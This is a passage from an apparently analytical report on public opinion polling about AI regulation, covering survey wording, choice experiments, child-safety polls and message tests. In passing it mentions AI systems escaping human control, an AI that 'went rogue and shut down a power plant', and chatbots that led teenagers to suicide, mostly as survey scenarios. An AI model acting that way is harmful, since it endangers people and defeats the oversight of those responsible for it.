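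| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

These objections reasonably summarize what opponents of regulation argue. Support for these proposals was lower than the 78% who preferred standards to no regulation, but they differ too much to show how much of the drop the objections caused. The proposal with the lowest support was the only one in the table whose objection mentioned China. Republicans backed it 49% to 33%.

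The objections all describe losses to companies, innovation or the country. None mentions that the respondent herself might pay more for a product or wait longer for a treatment. Her support for safety testing therefore shows only that she would accept some harm to the AI industry.

### A data centre with and without AI rules

The institute tested most directly how the alternative offered affects voters' answers with questions about data centres. In one, voters chose between allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific regulation and not allowing new ones. In another, the second option had the same wording, but the first came with "AI guardrails", which could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining.

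| Alternative to a local ban | Ban | Allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The same 1,007 people answered both questions, so at least 19% of them stopped supporting the ban when guardrails were an option. Support for the ban fell by 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Democrats were then evenly divided, with 44% for each option, while Republicans preferred the data centre with guardrails by 54% to 29%.

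People who changed their answer when the alternative changed were being consistent. Suppose that keeping data centres out costs a household $300 a year in lost local tax revenue. A resident who would pay $500 a year to avoid an unregulated data centre, but only $100 to avoid one with guardrails, should accept a ban if the alternative is an unregulated data centre and reject it if the alternative is one with guardrails. If a poll reports support for a costly restriction without naming the alternative, readers can't tell what respondents were comparing it with.

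It is less clear why rules for AI would make a building more welcome. The guardrails would do nothing about noise, water or electricity bills, and few of the opponents in the August survey described earlier gave AI safety as their reason. Some voters may have seen the data centre as a bargaining chip, something to allow in return for rules they wanted anyway. Others may have responded to any reassurance at all. Two other organisations softened opposition with quite different ones:

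- A poll for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, found voters receptive to local data centres that run on wind and solar power. The polling firm described the results in Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026).
- The Rainey Center, a US policy organisation, told voters that some newer facilities use cooling systems that need very little water. After hearing this, 37% became more supportive and 6% less.

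The institute concludes that voters' clearest opposition is to data centres without rules. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also found majority opposition when it surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% opposed local data centres, up 12 points in four months, while views of AI in general stayed about the same. If concern about unregulated AI were the main cause, opposition to data centres and views of AI would probably have moved together.

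Describing data centres more favourably can reverse the result. In May, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) described a data centre as a building whose computers power the internet for remote work, telehealth and streaming. Respondents favoured a new one in their community by 49% to 40%.

The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates the institute's result by claiming majority support for data centres with guardrails. When voters could also choose a ban, only 47% chose data centres with guardrails. In a third question 73% did, but the only other option was a data centre without rules, which 6% chose. Voters who wanted no data centre had to choose guardrails or say they were unsure. At least 11% of voters chose guardrails in that question but chose a ban when it was an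 option.

### The institute's aims and its panel

The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but it also campaigns for regulation. Its earlier press release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, says that Daniel Colson founded the organisation to advocate oversight of AI and reduce potentially catastrophic risks, and that its "core mission" was to show that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation. In Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, Colson welcomed strong support in both parties for "core policy asks".

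An organisation with this mission has a reason to word questions in favour of regulation, as it did in its one-sided description of the no-regulation option. To its credit, it publishes the full questionnaire, so readers can check its claims about objections.

The respondents came from online opt-in panels supplied by Cint, a company that connects pollsters with survey takers, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. The institute weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. As with Rethink Priorities' panel, this cannot correct for every difference from other voters. Some groups were small, including Hispanic respondents, who numbered only 55, or about 5% of the sample, before weighting raised their share to 11%. A few unusual answers in a group that small can noticeably change its result.

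In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This is some evidence that the panel was sound at the time. But YouGov used identical wording, so any slant in the questions would have appeared in both sets of results.

### The Maryland survey with arguments on both sides

The Program for Public Consultation, part of the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy, gave much more space to arguments against regulation. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, with a margin of error of three points. Respondents spent about 20 minutes reading background information on AI, then arguments for and against specific proposals. They rated how convincing they found each argument before favouring or opposing the proposal. Experts from each side had reviewed the material for accuracy and balance, according to the program's *Majorities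 of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full questionnaire. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most convincing argument on each side, counting everyone who found an argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Proposal | Convinced by arguments for | Convinced by arguments against | Favour | Oppose |
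|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI before use in important decisions | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% | 20% |
| Audit such AI once it is in use | No separate arguments | No separate arguments | 78% | 23% |
| Disclose how AI was trained, on request | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% | 26% |
| Label deepfakes | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% | 20% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% | 20% |
| Seek a treaty against autonomous weapons | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% | 26% |

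Deepfakes are realistic but false images, audio or video made with AI, and autonomous weapons select and fire on targets without a human decision. The first three proposals concerned AI that helps decide matters such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. No proposal dealt directly with AI that escapes human control, so the survey shows little about what people think of measures against it. The background material mentioned that danger, along with some experts' view that it is exaggerated.

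Most respondents found both sides convincing, which a forced choice would not have shown. The argument about lost innovation, made in the debate on testing, was that caution would slow development, companies would pass their costs on to consumers, and people could miss out on many benefits of AI. Sixty percent of respondents found it convincing, including 20% who found it very convincing. Yet 79% then favoured testing, so at least 39% found the argument convincing and still wanted the tests.

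The argument may have changed some minds, but the survey cannot show how many, because respondents did not give an opinion on testing before they read the arguments. A 2024 round found 81% in favour, but those respondents had also read both sides first.

Lost innovation was one of the less convincing arguments against testing. The most convincing, at 69%, was that federal officials would gain too much power over AI and could build their own political bias into the tests. Opponents of regulation may therefore persuade more people by appealing to distrust of government than by promising faster progress. One argument for testing was that caution is better than a huge mess later, even if it slows innovation, and 84% found it convincing.

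A high rating does not always mean that an argument persuaded someone. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to find the innovation argument convincing (65% to 57%), but also slightly more likely to favour testing (84% to 81%). Independents were the least likely to find either side's argument convincing, and only 63% of them favoured testing. Some people may call most arguments convincing and accept most proposals.

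The Maryland researchers did not offer a "not sure" option in the final question, which raises both support and opposition compared with the institute's polls. If we exclude unsure respondents from the institute's figures, the three proposals for testing or review in the objections table have between 72% and 85% support, a range that includes Maryland's 79%. Standards over no regulation would have 91%. This suggests that large majorities still support testing after hearing a fair account of the other side, but that the institute's most lopsided result partly reflects the weak alternative. The comparison is rough because the policies differ, and Maryland also used opt-in panels, including Cint's, so the two surveys share that weakness.

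Some of the support in the Maryland survey was lukewarm. Respondents also rated each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Seventy percent rated testing above 5, so at least 9% of respondents favoured it but found it no more than tolerable. They might be the first to change their minds if testing proved expensive.

Of the arguments in the two surveys, the warning in the Maryland survey about costs for consumers comes closest to describing a personal sacrifice, though it included no amount. Higher prices would hurt poorer households most, and support for testing was lower among people with incomes below $30,000 (72%) than among those with incomes above $150,000 (87%). But support also rose with education, from 75% of people with a high-school education or less to 93% of those with a postgraduate degree. Since education and income tend to go together, the difference in support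 between income groups may have little to do with the price of AI.

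## Experiments on who should make the rules

A voter who wants strict rules may still reject a bill because she distrusts the body that would write or enforce them, as the Maryland survey's most convincing objection to AI testing suggests. Unlike a poll about a single bill, a choice experiment can separate her view of the rule from her view of the rule-maker.

### How a choice experiment weighs one feature

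The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran such an experiment in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three for each of the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

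- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- The authors were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules applied at either the national or the international level.

Suppose a respondent sees a national safety rule written by technology firms next to an international innovation rule written by governments, and picks the first. Her choice does not reveal whether she valued safety, trusted the firms or wanted her own country to keep control. But the survey software combined the features at random, so researchers can work out the effect of each one from many such choices:

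1. They take all the proposals meant to strengthen safety and calculate how often respondents chose them. The answer was about 56%.
2. They do the same for the proposals meant to strengthen innovation, which respondents chose about 44% of the time.
3. They subtract one share from the other. The difference, 12.5 points before rounding, is the effect of the purpose.

Governments wrote about half of the safety proposals and about half of the innovation proposals. A preference for governments therefore raises both shares equally and cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other.

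The 12.5-point gap understates the margin by which safety would win a direct vote. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so when both were for safety, one still had to lose, which pulls safety's average towards 50%. When the two purposes competed, respondents must have picked safety about 61% of the time, and Americans about 65%. Both figures are below the 70% to 90% who chose caution in the American safety-or-speed polls, among people who picked a side.

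One reason is that the author and level also influenced people's choices. Another is that some respondents answered carelessly. About 39% failed a demanding check of whether they had read a question to the end, and respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, whatever it contained. Such random answers do not favour either purpose, but they make every effect look smaller.

The table shows how many points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal, or took away from it.

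| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Technology firms rather than government | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | −10.5 | −4.0 |

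Chance could explain the safety effects in India and China, the effects of the rule-maker in India and South Africa, and the effect of international rules in the United States.

Overall, a rule's purpose mattered about four times as much as either who wrote it or whether it was national or international. People would therefore accept a rule-maker they like less to get a purpose they like more. The estimates imply that a national safety rule written by technology firms would win 53% of its comparisons, while an international innovation rule written by governments would win 47%. In China, who wrote the rule mattered far more than its purpose. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to choose firms over the government in a survey, but the result at least shows that safety does not come first everywhere.

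The preference for safety varied little across areas of AI, from 11.8 points in policing to 13.7 in warfare. Preferences on the other two features varied more. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for rules about the workplace, where firms already make most decisions. They cared most about international rules in warfare, where one country's weapons threaten another.

### What the preference for safety leaves out

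The experiment suggests that most people, at least outside India and China, would rather have AI rules that protect them than rules that promote the technology. It is weaker evidence of how they weigh safety against economic benefit, because "technological innovation" is not the same as income. Before the workplace comparisons, respondents read that AI could bring productivity and economic growth but could also replace many jobs. They still favoured safety by 12.1 points. But a call-centre worker who had just read about AI replacing call-centre staff may have taken "safety against AI harms" to mean keeping her wage, and so chosen it for economic reasons.

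None of the proposals included a trade-off. The safety proposals, for example, did not mention less innovation, higher prices or longer waits. The experiment therefore shows what people prefer, but not how much they would give up to get it.

The preference for safety may also be mild. Respondents rated every proposal from 1 to 7, and safety proposals averaged about 4.7, compared with 4.5 for innovation proposals. People who must choose can pick safety even if they prefer it only slightly, so a clear majority for safety doesn't necessarily mean that many people would make a large sacrifice for it.

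Lundgren and Tallberg found that the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with a high income, a high level of education and a managerial or professional job than among people with none of these. Richer people can pay more, so a survey that measured the value of safety in dollars would give extra weight to people who care less about it relative to innovation.

### Whom Americans would trust with powerful AI

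*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) offered Americans a choice of rule-makers that was not limited to governments and technology firms. The researchers, who work at the US research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US population. They presented their results at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

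Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a scale up to 10, 78% gave a 6 or more, and 48% gave a 10. They then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, a private firm, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight at all and "none of the above".

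"None of the above" was the most common answer. Of the people who picked one of the six options, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership.

Yet 72% of the same sample rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading that high. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans can see AI as a national contest and still trust shared institutions to oversee it. However, they report the preference for partnerships only for the whole sample, not separately for those who most want the United States to lead.

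Their statistical model gives some support to the conclusion. It estimates how a one-point rise in a rating changes the odds of picking each body rather than "none of the above", holding the other ratings and respondents' age, sex and income constant.

| One point higher on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | US government | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of US leadership | +18% | +28% | +26% | +19% |
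| Concern about Chinese leadership | No clear change | No clear change | +14% | +11% |
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | No clear change | +12% | −9% |

Americans who valued their country's lead were more likely to choose every kind of body, including a multinational one, so wanting to lead apparently did not turn them against sharing control. Those who feared China, however, tended to prefer American institutions. A politician who wants support for an international body would therefore probably do better to talk about the need for monitoring than about the danger of China winning.

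The question has two weaknesses. Managing and operating AI is different from making rules for it, and someone could want companies to run the systems while the government inspects them. "None of the above" is also ambiguous. The researchers treat it as giving no opinion, but people could equally choose it because they distrust every body on the list. *AI Governance*, by the AI policy organisation Fathom, gives some reason to take the second reading seriously. In its own polling, Fathom found that Americans of both parties overwhelmingly wanted guardrails but had little confidence that either government or industry would provide them.

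### How trust and perceived risk go with support

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether trust predicts support for much stricter measures, using a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. One set of questions covered public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. Another covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

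The researchers estimated how strongly each attitude was associated with support, holding the other attitudes, personal characteristics and exposure to AI constant. They measured everything in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers are spread. For perceived risk, one standard deviation was about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale.

| One standard deviation more | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
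|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear link |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk had by far the strongest association with support for a slowdown. Among otherwise similar people, those who perceived the risk as one standard deviation higher supported a slowdown by about 0.8 points more on the seven-point scale. One standard deviation more trust in government was associated with only about a quarter of a point more support.

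Trust in government has almost no correlation with support for slowing or banning AI until the researchers account for the other kinds of trust. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and trust in the companies goes with less support for restrictions, so the two tendencies roughly cancel out. Raising trust in government would therefore increase support for restrictions only if it did not also raise trust in the companies, and only if trust causes support, which a single survey cannot establish.

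"Trust" may also be the wrong word for what the researchers measured. Two of their three questions about government asked whether it has the power to regulate AI. When they used only the question about trust, the link with support for a slowdown fell from 0.16 to 0.08. People may care less about whether officials mean well than about whether they could enforce a rule. This would make sense for a costly rule, since an unenforceable one would burden the companies and users who obeyed it without making anyone much safer.

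The large effect of perceived risk also needs some caution, because agreement bias could raise the scores for both perceived risk and support for bans. All four questions about risk asked people to agree that AI is or may be harmful, and all three questions about bans asked them to agree with a ban. The questions on slowing AI included one in which agreement meant opposition, which helps to correct for this bias, and there the effect of perceived risk was smaller. The bias does seem to be present in the survey. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI, while 37% agreed with a statement that they opposed it. The shares add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some people agreed with both.

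On the seven-point scale, respondents gave an average of 4.4 to the statement that AI may harm them personally and 5.1 to the statement that it may harm future generations. Many Americans therefore seem to see more danger for future generations than for themselves. Bullock and colleagues combined these answers into one score, so their model cannot show which worry does more to raise support for restrictions.

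### When other countries follow the same rule

An international agreement can reassure people that their country will not be the only one slowing down. It works only if enough of the countries that build AI take part and comply. Otherwise, the countries that slow down are left at a disadvantage while the danger continues elsewhere.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested part of this idea with a choice experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. Between June and August 2024, 45,135 adults compared international agreements that varied at random in four features:

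- how many of 195 countries took part, from 40 to 160
- who led the drafting: the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together
- whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent
- which problem the agreement covered, such as autonomous weapons, lost jobs or the use of personal data.

Respondents most strongly preferred broad participation. They also favoured leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may consider broad agreements more effective. People may also think it fairer for the same rule to apply to everyone, and the experiment cannot separate these motives.

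A country can sign an agreement and still break it, although enforcement makes this less likely. The number of countries that sign is a poor measure of how much AI development an agreement covers. The six countries in the survey account for over 75% of global investment in AI development, so an agreement among 160 countries could leave out most of that investment, while one among 40 could include nearly all of it.

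This experiment may also explain why Americans in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* were indifferent between national and international rules. "International level" could mean a treaty that binds China or one that binds only America's allies. Respondents could have pictured different treaties, and their preferences could have cancelled out.

### Conditions for accepting a rule

The evidence is strongest for two conditions, because researchers varied them at random. People are more willing to back an agreement when many other countries join it. They also care who writes the rule. Rules written by governments get modestly more support than rules written by firms in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, and much more in China, but Brazilians slightly prefer firms.

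The evidence that people must trust the rule-making body is weaker, because no study randomly assigned trust. Trust may have more to do with who people want to make the rules than with whether they want rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with more confidence in their government were more likely to prefer rules written by governments, but no more likely to agree that AI requires regulation.

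All of these studies described rules that required no sacrifice from the respondent. The conditions could matter more if the rules did require one. Someone may not mind which agency runs a free programme, yet refuse to pay $20 a month to one she thinks is incompetent. She might also refuse to wait an extra year for her father's treatment while companies in another country ignore the rule.

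## The Institute for Family Studies polls and a test of messages about children

In September 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a US think tank that promotes marriage and family life, worked with YouGov to ask 2,000 Americans of voting age which of two policies Congress should prioritize. One was to prevent states from passing AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth". The other was to pass "guardrails to protect children" from harms that AI can cause, including suicide, sexual exploitation and addiction. The IFS's *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% chose the guardrails, including 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters.

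### What people gave up by choosing the guardrails

Respondents did not have to give up anything to choose the guardrails. The question mentions losses only for technology companies, not higher prices, later medical treatments or a Chinese lead in AI, while the harms to children are among the worst a parent can imagine. Someone who would refuse to pay even a dollar a month for safer chatbots could still choose the guardrails.

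The two policies are also compatible, since Congress could both pass national rules to protect children and stop the states from adding their own. Respondents chose only which should come first, so the 10% who picked the other option may still want children protected.

Three months earlier, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, IFS had asked about such laws without mentioning children. The table shows the results, from the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), beside those from September.

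| Group | Opposed the ban on state laws, June | Put guardrails for children first, September |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 90% |
| Harris voters | 65% | 95% |
| Trump voters | 44% | 89% |

In June, 27% were unsure, but in September only two of the 2,000 respondents said they did not know. Many people apparently had no firm view on the powers of the states but found it easy to choose between children and technology companies. The gap between the two groups of voters also shrank from 21 points to six. Mentioning children probably explains part of this change but may not explain all of it, because the June question asked about a single policy and the September question asked about priorities.

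IFS campaigns on this issue, and Toscano and Stone (2026) acknowledge in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it has publicly warned against overriding state AI laws. But it publishes the full wording of its September questions, and it randomised the order of the two options. In the September poll, 90% agreed that families should be able to sue over harms to children caused by AI. In a later IFS poll, which used a different polling company and different questions, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for such harms.

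### Whether children matter more than other victims

On 7 May 2026 the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what AI systems should be evaluated for. IFS's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88% wanted evaluations for national security and 87% for effects on the well-being of children and families. The one-point difference is well within the margin of error, so support for the two was about equal.

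IFS considers the figure for children more revealing because AI experts seldom focus on families, so the public probably did not get the idea from them. But people may approve of any safety check that places no burden on them. A majority wanted AI evaluated for each of the 11 kinds of harm IFS listed.

Toscano and Stone asked almost 6,200 people whether a company should face major fines or penalties in each of five cases. Their survey offers a better comparison because the cases included harm to a teenager alongside other kinds of harm.

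| What the AI system did | Support for major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for penalties seems to depend more on the severity of the harm than on the victim's age. It was no higher for a teenager's death than for a terrorist plot or a power cut, and it was lowest for bad study help, which also affects young people.

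Toscano and Stone also tested whether the issue could win votes. They described a candidate for Congress, randomly varying the candidate's party and position on AI, and asked respondents whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates who wanted to make companies liable for harms to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Those who wanted to block state AI laws, or to speed up permits for power plants that supply data centres, gained support among neither group nationally. But the researchers did not include a candidate who wanted companies to be liable for harms to adults, so voters may have liked liability itself rather than the focus on children.

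### What the polls say about loved ones

In its article on the September poll, IFS explains the 90% by saying that most people like innovation but do not want it if "our loved ones", and children above all, have to suffer for it. The data support only the narrower claim that nearly everyone puts children first when a question sets severe harm to them against the growth of an industry.

IFS did not ask in this poll whether people welcome innovation, but its next survey suggests that most do not welcome AI. 36% of voters called AI a big threat, 35% concerning, 21% intriguing and 8% exciting. They were more positive about its use in science. When IFS showed them a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that faster scientific progress through AI would bring enormous gains, without naming him, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. Many respondents may therefore see little loss in slower AI development,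 except where it delays science.

The question referred to children in general, so applying the results to "loved ones" is also an interpretation. Parents and people without children answered the same question, and neither had to think of anyone they knew. IFS could have tested whether love makes a difference by randomly varying whose child the question mentioned. The poll also provides no evidence about partners or ageing parents.

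### How the Seismic Foundation tested its messages

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, wanted to know which arguments about AI would move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 it showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the danger that AI destroys humanity. There were three messages on each theme. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe the method, which is called maximum difference scaling:

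1. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling.
2. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message three or four times on average.
3. The researchers compared how often people picked each message as the most compelling and how often as the least. A message picked equally often as each scored about zero.

This method prevents people from calling everything important, as they can when they rate each message separately.

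The message about jobs ranked first, followed by the one about children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

The three messages about children were also the most consistent, all doing about equally well. The average for mental health depended heavily on one message, in which someone said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the average rose to zero. Existential risk also had only three messages, and a different three might have done better.

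Messages about children and jobs worked best with people aged 65 and over who had adult children. Among people without children, the children theme ranked second. It also appealed more to women than to men. Messages about existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many older respondents were thinking as grandparents. That is plausible, but not everyone with adult children has grandchildren. The result for people without children suggests that the messages also appeal to a general wish to protect the young, so responses to them do not measure how much more people care about their own families.

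The scores are also only relative. Respondents had to choose some messages as most compelling and others as least compelling, even if they found all 18 moving or all 18 dull. The test therefore shows that people found messages about existential risk less compelling than those about jobs or children, but not that they were unmoved by them.

Later research suggests that campaigners can still mention catastrophe. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) examined the reactions of conservative and liberal focus groups, whose members turned a dial up or down as they listened. The story that worked with both men and women, and with both conservatives and liberals, began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. The study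 was small, but it suggests that people may take a distant danger more seriously after hearing about a real incident.

### Why a compelling message is not a price

A ranking of messages does not show whether people would accept costly safety measures. In Seismic's test, respondents judged which messages would make them more likely to act, for example by contacting a representative or signing a petition, which takes a minute. They did not have to support a particular rule, and they were not told how much safer a rule would make anyone or what it would cost.

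Suppose a retired woman picks a message about chatbots and teenagers as the most compelling of four. She might still refuse to pay $20 a month for a rule that makes chatbots safer for teenagers, because she thinks the companies should pay or doubts that the rule would work. Her neighbour might prefer the message about jobs but gladly pay the $20 because he has a 14-year-old at home.

A theme can rank first without making people want a rule. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

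A choice experiment that included a monthly cost could measure how expensive a policy that protects children must become before people prefer a cheaper one that protects someone else.

### Why existential risk came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people do not respond to warnings of extinction:

- People push away reminders of their own death, according to what psychologists call terror management theory.
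- They underestimate how fast something grows if it keeps doubling, so predictions of rapid AI progress sound unrealistic.
- They engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. Their results also count against the first mechanism, that reminders of death put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although both concern mass death. In focus groups, people discussing children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The third mechanism fits better, because a parent can more easily imagine losing a child to a chatbot than the end of humanity.

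*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public talk and discussion about AI at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 50%. Afterwards it was 70%, and 96% of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority. These people did not shut out the frightening message, but they had chosen to attend, and anyone who avoids thinking about death would probably have stayed at home.

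A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the danger is real. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is that low may see little reason to sign a petition, even if she isn't avoiding the subject.

Others may take the danger seriously but rank it below other problems. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction mentioned that other priorities were more important, with climate change a common example. People may also doubt that they can do anything about extinction, while a petition against a chatbot company seems more likely to work.

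If people are avoiding the subject, they might give up more for safety once they had thought about it, but if they do not believe in the risk, they will probably give up little until new evidence persuades them. Seismic could test which explanation is right by first asking respondents how likely they think extinction is. If people who put the chance at 30% still ranked the theme last, disbelief could not be the main reason.

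### Parents and other adults

Parents of young children were among the least cautious about AI in two YouGov surveys of about 1,100 US adult citizens each, in late March and early April 2026. If love for their own children made people want to restrict AI, these parents should have been among the most cautious.

| View | Parents of children under 18 | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Letting children use AI tools is a bad idea | 42% | 58% |
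| Letting children use AI tools is a good idea | 30% | 13% |
| AI will have a positive effect on my own life | 44% | 27% |
| I have a great deal of trust in AI to give accurate information | 21% | 8% |

Age, rather than becoming a parent, could explain much of why parents of children under 18 are more open to AI than other adults. These parents are mostly of working age, while the other adults include many retired people. The other adults also include parents of grown children, the group that responded most strongly to Seismic's messages about children.

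Parents also have practical reasons to like AI. In the YouGov surveys, half had used it for health advice and 34% to help with homework. Restricting these tools would take away something useful to them, even if it also protected their children. But parents can let a child use a chatbot and still want strict rules for the company that makes it, and YouGov did not ask about rules.

Fathers were more likely than mothers to think it was a good idea to let children use AI tools (37% to 24%). This matches the Fox News poll, in which fathers leaned towards rapid development and mothers towards caution. But almost equal shares thought it was a bad idea (42% of fathers and 43% of mothers), so the difference in support was mainly because more mothers were undecided.

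In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Of the parents, 52% would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and about two-thirds would worry if the relationship were romantic. Among all respondents, 60% were concerned that AI would replace human relationships and 57% that it would cause mass unemployment. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A later survey by Futurion (2026) found that Swedes were even more pessimistic than people in those five countries, though they expected AI to help in a few areas, including healthcare.

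Toscano and Stone found that 38% of American parents who were registered voters worried about what AI would mean for their children's job prospects. Larger shares worried about their children's health (51%), safety from crime (50%) and education (47%). A parent with limited money and time may want AI made safe but still prefer to spend them on a doctor or a tutor.

### Restrictions that parents would have to live with

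Restrictions on AI in schools affect parents more directly than rules for technology companies, because their own children lose access to the tools. In July 2026 the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked 2,000 parents of school-age children about pausing the introduction of AI into schools. *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reports that 75% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among parents of high-school students, whose children are closest to needing AI at work.

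Other polls from 2026 make parents look much keener on AI in schools:

- Surveys with the polling company Morning Consult between March and May found that 60% of school parents supported the use of AI in classrooms, five points more than in November, according to Beecher Local's *Survey* (2026).
- In May, 63% of parents wanted their child's school to focus on teaching students to use AI effectively, and only about one in eight thought schools should not touch it at all, as the National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026) reports.
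- A survey of 2,053 parents in July, the same month as the IFS poll, also found that most supported AI in schools. It came from a group that promotes school choice, which published it as the National School Choice Awareness Foundation's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It’s Used Matters* (2026).

Some parents probably hold both views. A "pause" sounds temporary, so a parent can support one and still want her son to learn to use AI once the school has worked out how to handle it. Education Week reported that American mothers in a late 2025 survey of 2,290 worried about how much schools emphasised educational technology, but also thought their children needed to learn to use AI for their future careers. For these mothers, concern for their children is a reason both to restrict AI and to allow it. None of the polls measured how much career preparation parents would give up for a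 safer classroom.

Parents also favour limits on chatbots at home. Education Week reports that in a February 2026 poll of 1,511 parents of public-school pupils, 79% wanted minors to need a parent's permission to use a chatbot, and 85% wanted chatbots to alert parents if a child discussed anything harmful or illegal. These rules would take some of parents' time, but children would lose more freedom and privacy than parents would.

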